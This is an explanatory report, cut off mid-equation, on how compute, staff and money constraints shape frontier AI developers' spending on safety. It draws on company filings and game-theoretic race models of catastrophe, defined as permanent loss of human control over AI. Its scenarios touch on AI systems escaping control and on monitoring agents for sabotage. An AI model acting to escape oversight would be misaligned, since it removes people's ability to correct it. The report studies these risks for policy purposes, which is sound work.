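# How scarce compute, talent and money shape safety investment in the race to build advanced AI

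## What is scarce and who divides it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Each has limited chips, skilled people, money and time, and must divide them among building stronger models, serving paying customers and working on safety. Its rivals face the same choice, and what they decide affects what is best for it. If building advanced AI first brings a large extra reward, the companies are in a race, where each one's best speed depends on how fast the others go.

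Safety research is work that makes models less likely to cause serious harm, or that finds out whether they would. It draws on the same compute, talent and money as capability research, which makes models more able. This section asks whether safety work shrinks or grows when these resources become scarcer, and whether giving it more of them reduces the risk of serious harm.

### Four scarce inputs

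Compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, is usually an AI developer's largest expense. Developers use it to train, study and run models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Anthropic is the best-documented developer because it published a prospectus for a share offering in October 2026. Much of what follows therefore describes Anthropic, and other developers may differ.

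Money turns into compute slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from a chip's sale to its operation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series finds that chip production in 2025 was limited by shortages of advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's parts, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Adding more of the other inputs achieves little while these are short. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year.

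Money was probably not Anthropic's scarcest input in mid-2026. The company held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents on 30 June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, yet it told investors that customer demand consistently exceeded its available compute. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owed $70.7 billion under purchase and lease agreements, mostly for computing, in the 12 months after 30 September, so it had less cash to spare than the June balance suggests.

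Skilled people are even harder to buy in quantity. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to its prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that when Meta turned toward frontier AI in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Such offers can attract researchers, but mostly by moving them from one employer to another. The number of experienced safety researchers grows only as people spend years on the work, usually under someone who already knows how to do it, so a developer cannot double that number by next quarter by doubling its salary budget.

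Compute can replace some of researchers' labour by running coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. The value of the agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But usage is a poor guide to how much research judgement the agents replace, and judgement may be the scarce resource.

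Calendar time is the only input that a developer cannot buy. Extra chips and staff speed up work that can be done in parallel, but they do little for steps that must happen in sequence. For example, a team cannot study how a new model behaves until someone has trained it. A developer can gain time by delaying a model, but the disadvantage of delaying depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

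### One pool of chips, three uses

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) sorts a developer's compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. The third use is inference, which means running finished models for paying customers. An hour of a chip's time spent on one use is unavailable for the other two.

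In its prospectus, as Gan quotes it, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit can replace another. Research, model development, paying customers and the company's internal work all draw on it. Safety is not a separate item in that list but falls somewhere within research and model development. Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

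Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, compared with at most 44 percent a year earlier. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66 percent. Free public access accounted for the small remainder.

Some compute can also be hard to move from one use to another. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI points out that a developer may be unable to switch those machines to research. Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, its infrastructure may suit them badly. For example, a cluster built for training could be poor at running models for customers.

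Most of the pool comes with long contracts. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business through April 2036 and must pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the agreement. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations across all suppliers total $900.9 billion and run to 2045. Some deals are easier to leave. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX, the parent of its rival SpaceXAI, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

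The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from* notes that a developer fixes the size of its pool of compute years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. The developer can redivide that pool much faster. Safety research competes mainly in this division, for chips that the company has already promised to pay for.

### How much compute the main developers use

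Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would supply the same capacity. The table gives its estimates for December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100 equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
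|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals are wide enough that OpenAI may not actually be ahead of Google DeepMind. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference.

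These totals are already out of date. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Spending does not translate exactly into chips, so the ranking at the end of 2026 is uncertain.

Epoch AI estimates, more tentatively, that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most chips did other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Developers can therefore still outbid other users for chips, but the hourly rent for a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

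### Who decides

Company leaders divide these resources directly and seldom explain their choices. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic does not disclose how it splits compute between training, research and serving. Its ownership rules show who could overrule the managers. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders are to control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to weigh its stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' profits.

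At Google and Meta, the parent company decides how many chips its AI laboratory gets before the laboratory divides them. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the laboratory shares the other half with products such as recommender systems.

Investors and customers have little formal power relative to the money they provide. Amazon has put $13 billion into Anthropic without receiving a vote or a board seat. Mint reports that Amazon has also offered up to $15 billion in financing, in portions that depend on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity. Terms like these reward a company for getting more compute but don't determine how it divides that compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* describes Amazon and Google as simultaneously Anthropic's investors, chip suppliers, resellers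 and competitors. Customers influence how compute is divided by buying services, because fulfilling each purchase takes chips.

Philanthropies and governments mostly act from outside the companies that develop AI. They can pay for safety researchers at universities, non-profit groups and public institutes, and governments can also make rules for developers. Few rules so far cover how developers divide their compute, talent and money. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and accept independent auditors, but, as Gan observes, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

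### Share, amount and cost

The safety share is the fraction of a resource that goes to safety work, and it means little until one knows the total: all compute, research compute, staff or spending. The safety amount is the absolute quantity. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and gives 10 percent to safety, which is 10 units. A year later it has 300 units and gives 6 percent, which is 18. The share has fallen by two fifths and the amount has risen by 80 percent:

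$$\frac{0.06 \times 300}{0.10 \times 100} = 1.8$$

Whether that counts as progress depends on whether safety problems grow with the models. If a given problem needs a fixed number of experiments, 18 units are better than 10. If the problems grow with the models, safety work has to be compared with everything else the developer does, which has more than tripled, from 90 units to 282.

Opportunity cost is what a resource would have yielded in its best other use. For chips, it can far exceed the rent. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. The next dollar spent on serving would probably earn less than that average. But while customers are waiting for capacity, an hour of chip time used for safety research costs the company the revenue it could have earned by selling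 that hour. If demand drops, so does the opportunity cost. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that customers can leave at any time while the cloud bills stay. Safety researchers could then use idle chips under a fixed contract at almost no extra cost, although the company might have to spend less on their salaries.

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a system safely rather than as fast as possible. For example, a developer loses time when it holds back a finished model for a month of testing, and loses performance when it blocks some harmless requests along with dangerous ones.

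Spillover can lower that tax. Spillover is the part of safety work that also makes models more capable, or the part of capability work that also makes them safer. A developer has a commercial reason to fund safety work with a large spillover, but the same work may lead to more dangerous models sooner.

### What counts as safety work

Spillover also makes the safety share hard to measure, because the same work can reasonably be counted as safety, product or security spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, and also produces the obedient assistant that customers pay for. Protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, keeps a dangerous system away from criminals and a valuable asset away from competitors. Staff who monitor AI agents may catch both sabotage and ordinary software faults.

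The definition of safety work can change a developer's measured safety share several times over. If a developer uses 4 percent of its compute for research into dangerous behaviour, 5 percent for instruction training and 3 percent for monitoring, its safety share is 4 percent on a narrow definition and 12 percent on a broad one. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer's job is training or inference, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Developers also have trouble with this distinction. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety rests on best-effort labels for a single week.

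### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that managers who are short of chips or staff cut safety research first, because that loss is the least visible. Serving customers brings in revenue now, and rivals' releases set deadlines for capability research. The benefits of safety research come later and go partly to people outside the company.

On the other hand, scarcity slows capability research, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new level of capability. Gan's model includes this effect and an opposing one. When progress is slower, people use each imperfect model for longer, and every month of use carries some risk.

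Both effects can operate at once, so the outcome depends on their sizes. Suppose a shortage delays a dangerous capability from month 12 to month 15. A safety team that keeps 80 percent of its resources does as much work before the capability arrives as it would have done without the shortage, since 15 × 0.8 = 12. With 60 percent, it does a quarter less. A chip shortage across the whole industry can delay every developer, but a shortage at one company leaves its rivals on schedule and gives the world little extra time.

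## Models of rivals that split a budget between speed and safety

When a developer loses chips or staff, its best response depends on what its rivals do, and theirs depends on what it does. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, specifying what each player can choose and what each outcome is worth to them. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. These models can show which assumptions lead scarcity to raise or lower the risk of disaster. The disaster probabilities below follow from those assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk.

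### A race in which caution costs speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. The winner succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

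Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. Teams do not mind who wins when $e = 0$, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when $e = 1$.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth $se$. But with $n$ equal teams, the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

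$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. With $\mu = e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the disaster risk rises from 50 to 80 percent. Less enmity lowers the risk. So does a higher $\mu$, because differences in capability then matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up must cut its own safety below $s - \Delta$. Winning is then worth at most $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$, so the leader sets its safety at $\Delta/e$. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with maximum enmity ($e = 1$) has a safety level of only 0.3. Giving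 every team the same extra capability does not make the winner any safer, because the gap stays the same.

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes this race more dangerous. The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
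| All capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and weak teams seldom win. When all capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if the runner-up is close. Public knowledge is therefore usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but it can be safer when enmity $e$ and $\mu$ are both low. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high. At $\mu = 10$ and $e = 1$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because a weak team hardly ever wins against four others.

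The result about information depends heavily on the model's assumption that the team ahead wins for certain, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, instead uses a model in which the chance of winning rises gradually with performance. Public knowledge is then often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover a wide gap between them stop cutting corners. Greater enmity still raises the risk, so the finding about enmity looks more reliable than the one about information.

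In Emery and colleagues' model, the losers can also cause disasters. The more the risk depends on the losers, the more dangerous the race becomes. Losers tend to be weaker teams that skimped on safety, and each team has a reason to rely on the others' precautions.

These results don't directly show what happens when chips become scarce, because the teams have no budget to divide and their capability is set by chance. Studying scarcity requires a model in which total resources can change.

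### A small contest with a fixed budget

The following contest is an illustration rather than a published model. Each of $n$ firms has $R$ units of resources and splits them between speed $x$ and safety $s = R - x$. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all firms. If it wins, it avoids disaster with probability $s/(s+1)$. A firm's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 otherwise.

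Moving a little from safety to speed improves a firm's chance of winning and worsens its chance of avoiding disaster. When all firms behave alike, the two proportional changes cancel out at

$$\frac{n-1}{n\,x} = \frac{1}{s(s+1)}$$

With two firms, this becomes $s^2 + 3s = 2R$. If each firm has a budget of 2, 5 or 9 units, it spends 1, 2 or 3 units on safety, respectively. As budgets grow, the share spent on safety falls from 50 to 40 to 33 percent, and the disaster risk, $1/(s+1)$, falls from 50 to 33 to 25 percent. When budgets are smaller, firms in this model spend a larger share on safety but a smaller amount, and the risk is higher because it depends on the amount.

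Risk in the contest also rises when the same resources are split among more firms. Two firms with 5 units each face a risk of 33 percent, while five firms with 2 units each face a risk of 55 percent. The share spent on safety hardly changes, from 40 to 41 percent, but the winner has 0.8 units of safety instead of 2. Most of the increase in risk comes from the smaller budgets, since two firms with 2 units each would face a risk of 50 percent. A single firm with all 10 units could win with almost no speed and put nearly everything into safety, which would lower the risk to about 9 percent.

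If speed produces more capable AI systems that are harder to control, a fast firm probably needs more safety than a slow one. The versions so far leave this out. The next table adds two versions for two firms. The safety needed for a given level of risk grows in proportion to speed in one version and with the square of speed in the other.

| Chance of avoiding disaster | Units per firm | Safety share | Disaster risk |
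|---|---|---|---|
| $s/(s+1)$ | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| $s/(s+1)$ | 9 | 33% | 25% |
| $s/(s+x)$ | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| $s/(s+x)$ | 9 | 67% | 33% |
| $s/(s+x^2)$ | 2 | 70% | 21% |
| $s/(s+x^2)$ | 9 | 83% | 23% |

The units are arbitrary, so only changes within each version are meaningful. When the need for safety grows with the square of speed, larger budgets make the race slightly more dangerous. Each firm raises its safety investment from 1.4 to 7.5 units and devotes a larger share of its budget to safety, but its speed also rises from 0.6 to 1.5, which more than cancels the benefit. Scarcity can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how quickly safety becomes harder as AI models improve.

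### When dearer chips make development safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found a more general condition for this change of sign. Their firms do not have a fixed budget but buy compute at a price. Each firm uses an amount $X_p$ to improve performance and an amount $X_s$ to improve safety:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

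Here $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds of avoiding disaster, so $s = 3$ means a three-in-four chance of avoiding it. The exponents $\beta$ and $\alpha$ measure how strongly performance and safety, respectively, respond to compute. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the firm is.

With two identical firms, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. A higher price leads firms to buy less compute for both safety and performance, and multiplying both amounts by a factor $k$ multiplies the odds of safety by $k^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. If $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 2$, a firm that uses four times as much compute for each purpose doubles its performance but halves its odds of avoiding disaster. A 75 percent chance of safety (odds of three to one)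 would fall to 60 percent. With $\theta = 0.5$, the same expansion would improve the odds by 41 percent.

The small contest corresponds to $\alpha = \beta = 1$, with $\theta$ equal to 0, 1 and 2 in its three versions. That is why a larger budget has no effect in the version with $\theta = 1$.

The condition is difficult to apply to real developers. Without values for the three exponents, one cannot use the model to determine whether the rise in chip rents in early 2026 made development safer. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They cite a study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. But harmless answers in conversation may be weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would escape control.

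Jensen and colleagues also did not prove their conclusions mathematically. Their equations have no convenient exact solution, so the researchers used a computer to find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameters and kept the claims that held in every case they tried.

In the same model, a small subsidy to one firm can make disaster more likely by intensifying a close race. A large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as one wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the firm can spend its subsidized compute on safety. This benefit depends on the prize having a fixed size, because a firm that valued greater performance for its own sake would have a reason to keep hurrying even without a rival.

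If only a modest subsidy is possible, the best recipient depends on $\theta$. When $\theta$ is high, so that safety becomes much harder as performance rises, it is better to subsidize the more productive firm, because a longer lead takes pressure off the leader. When $\theta$ is very high, it is better to give no subsidy. When $\theta$ is low and every firm can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the less productive firm, which would otherwise cut corners on safety to keep up.

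Jensen and colleagues find that a donor or cloud company can make a disaster less likely by supporting the developer most worried about safety, if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the rival believes safety takes almost no effort. This works less reliably if the firms disagree only slightly about how much effort safety takes. If they differ instead in how much a disaster would harm them, subsidising the less worried firm is often safer. The more worried firm will not compromise much on safety to catch up, and the less worried firm has less reason to rush once it has a lead.

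*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary by one of the model's creators, concludes that changing compute prices alone does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such discounts reward safety directly, whereas a firm can spend the savings from an ordinary subsidy on speed.

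### More rivals, and racing at a loss

In the small contest, splitting a pool of resources among more firms barely changes total speed, which is 6.0 units with two firms and 5.9 with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In this model, dividing the industry's fixed pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

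In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the value is negative, but firms still race. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the researchers' institution at the University of Chicago, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win.

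The small contest can illustrate this reasoning if a disaster now costs every firm three times the value of the prize, whoever causes it. With 5 units per firm and the first safety formula, $s/(s+1)$, the balance condition becomes $s(s+1) = 4nx/(n-1)$.

- With two firms, the disaster risk is 23 percent, and winning has an expected value of +0.06 prizes.
- With three firms, the risk is 25 percent, and winning is worth exactly nothing, since $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$.
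- With five firms, the risk is 26 percent, and winning is worth −0.04 prizes. A rival's victory is worth −0.78, so each firm still wants to be the winner.

The critical number here is three, but it depends strongly on the assumed loss from a disaster. It falls to one if that loss is five times the prize instead of three times. A calculation like this cannot show whether the current number of frontier developers is above or below the real threshold.

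Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI. When the number of firms is below the critical number, extra resources can also lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, because each firm has room to spend more on safety as well as speed, but above that number they raise it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

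The change of sign that Jensen and colleagues found depends on the technology, specifically on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, whereas market structure determines the sign in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The small contest does not reproduce the latter reversal, even with a shared loss added. With the contest's first safety formula, larger budgets lower the risk for any number of firms. Timing may partly produce the reversal, since safety work delays AGI in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, while the contest has no arrival dates.

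*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that firms may race at a loss, using a different method that treats development as an investment a firm can make now or postpone. It identifies a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. The region shrinks when well-designed legal liability makes an unsafe launch more expensive, or when firms share the prize so that the one in second place loses less.

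According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one company in such a race can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company may call for regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone relieve it of the pressure to keep up.

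### Which incentives make rivals hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate three reasons a developer might hurry. It may be impatient, ignore part of the danger to others, or want to beat its rivals. His model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much compute to move from serving customers into capability research. Safety work receives a fixed 5 percent of compute, so this choice does not reduce the compute available for it. Capability research increases the risk mainly by leaving less time for safety knowledge to build up.

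Racing developers finish this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations.

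He then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger for a developer to accept the delay. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over time.

- Discounting means that a later payoff is worth less. At the assumed discount rate, this alone would make a developer accept a month's delay that lowered the hazard by 0.25 percentage points.
- The hazard externality is the part of the danger that falls on others. Each of three developers counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the requirement triples to 0.75 points.
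- The contest is the fear of losing the commercial prize to a faster rival.

At racing speed, waiting another month would reduce the hazard by 8.3 points, but the developers still do not wait. The contest has to account for the difference of about 7.5 points. However, Gan obtained this figure by assuming that racing developers put half of their compute into research, then choosing a contest strong enough to make them do so. The figure is therefore the strength of rivalry needed to explain that speed, not a measurement of actual rivalry.

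Gan removes the contest and the externality one after the other to see how much each removal narrows the gap in catastrophe probability. The results depend on which is removed first, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives every gain from speed, including the chance of winning, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. The table gives his results for two assumptions about the risk at full speed. The contest explains less of the gap when development is less dangerous to begin with.

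| Catastrophe probability at full speed | Gap closed by removing the contest first | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Over 90% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 44% |

The explanation works only in some scenarios. If the full-speed probability is below about 11.8 percent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the developers choose the assumed research share.

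In the model, forcing every developer to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule on research. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than if all of them were bound. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not slow the race in this model, because each signatory gains as much from speeding up as it would without the accord. However, the accord's audits could reduce the risk by improving safety work.

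Gan finds that complete openness would slow developers to the coordinated pace. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard that its research added. Real releases come late and leave much out, and rivals abroad can use them too, so the result does not show that releasing some models openly would slow anyone down.

### When rivals slow down unaided

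In Gan's model, developers choose one research share and keep it, but real developers can watch each other and react. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the frontier by slowing capability research so that safety work can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them.

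Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capability can at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as that firm gets further above the threshold. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

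In a simplified case, two firms' profits grow by 2 percent a month if both race and by 1 percent if both keep pace with safety, and racing carries a constant monthly risk of disaster. Both firms are better off keeping pace with safety if that risk is above 1 percent, but either can still be tempted to race while the other holds back.

Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities:

- If the hazard is low, the firms race.
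- If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so what each firm expects of the other can decide the outcome.
- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

Under pacing, the two firms may move separately. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may run some distance above the safety threshold and then pause until either safety or its rival catches up. The leader's existing systems continue to create risk during the pause.

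Extra resources for safety research could reduce the danger at a given level of capability. They could also make pacing easier to sustain, because developers could advance faster while safety kept up. But in the version of the model where risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm's capability becomes visible only when it releases a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what they learn later, whereas these firms can punish a rival that races ahead. The later result seems more relevant to frontier developers because they interact for years, but it covers only two firms, and a third could make monitoring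 and retaliation harder.

### Budgets, spillovers and prizes

Many of these results rely on simplifying assumptions about money, spillover and the reward for winning. A fixed budget is realistic over a few months, because developers contract for chips well in advance. Over several years, a developer that releases a strong model can attract more revenue and investment, which pay for both faster research and more safety work. The small contest leaves out this extra reward for speed. A temporary shortage could also do lasting damage to a careful developer if the developer loses income that would have paid for later safety research.

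Spillover from safety work to speed weakens the conflict between the two. Suppose two firms in the small contest have 5 units each, and every unit of safety work also adds half a unit of speed. Each firm then spends 3.2 units on safety instead of 2, and the disaster risk falls from 33 to 24 percent. Effective speed still rises, from 3.0 to 3.4 units. If faster development also made safety harder, some or all of this benefit could disappear.

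Safety work can also spill over to other firms. In the contest, only the winner's own safety work lowers the risk. If every firm could use all the others' results, the same spending would bring the risk down to about 20 percent, whether there were two firms with 5 units each or five firms with 2 each. Fragmentation would then do little harm on its own. But a firm that benefits from its rivals' safety research has less reason to pay for its own, so firms would probably spend less.

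The assumption of a single prize is more questionable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that being first is not always an advantage. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about customers and regulation. AI development may also have no finishing line, in which case companies compete only to stay ahead. They would still have a reason to hurry, especially if the gap between them is small, but losing one round would be less serious than losing everything.

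Companies could also agree to make the prize less unequal. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such an agreement to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every firm promises to give good causes a share of any extremely large profits. If firms value those causes at least somewhat more than a rival's success, losing becomes less bad relative to winning.

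For example, suppose two rivals with maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, and one is 0.5 ahead. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both pledge half of the prize and regard a donation as only 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625 and the leader's safety rises to 0.8. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain from joining the agreement, and gain most when competition is most dangerous. One of the main obstacles they identify is that the winner would still have to keep its promise after becoming extremely powerful.

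In an ordinary market, competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the model gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the agency loses reputation or is fined. An agency that prevents such accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the combined profits of the agencies and the provider.

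This conclusion does not carry over easily to frontier developers. They are like the provider in the model, which Tsoy finds may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full benefit of a safer model. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful. Markets work best against harms that customers can notice and blame on a particular company. Askell and colleagues note that buyers often cannot judge the safety of complex AI systems, and that companies tend to underinvest in preventing harm to people other than their customers. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a very strict one could reduce profits so much that the provider leaves the market.

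## A model of one developer's compute, with numbers

Most of the race models leave out paying customers, who compete with research for a developer's chips. Gan includes them in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, published in October 2026 and revised in November. His model follows one developer through the same takeoff period as his race model. A regulator divides the developer's compute to minimize the chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator must keep customers' losses within a set budget and may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

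### Research speed

Capability research receives a share $x$ of compute, safety research a share $s$ and customers a share $i$, with

$$x + s + i = 1$$

At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The total amount of compute, $K$, doubles every six months however the developer divides it. Capability, $F$, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at a pace of

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi_0 \cdot 10^{F}\sqrt{xK}$$

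The factor $10^F$ makes research ten times as productive by the end, because better models help build their successors. Gan sets the constant $\phi_0$ so that the full-speed takeoff period lasts 18 months. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

Halving the research share therefore does not double the time to completion. It cuts the pace at a given moment and capability by 29 percent, since $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. With a fixed amount of compute, the takeoff period would last $18 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 25.5$ months. But compute keeps growing, so the slower developer does its later research with more chips. The square root of compute doubles every 12 months, and completion comes when

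$$2^{t/12} - 1 = \sqrt{2}\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right) \approx 2.59$$

This gives $t \approx 22.1$ months, a delay of 4.1 months.

### Safety knowledge and danger

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$, which reduces all later danger by the factor $e^{-S}$. The stock grows each month by

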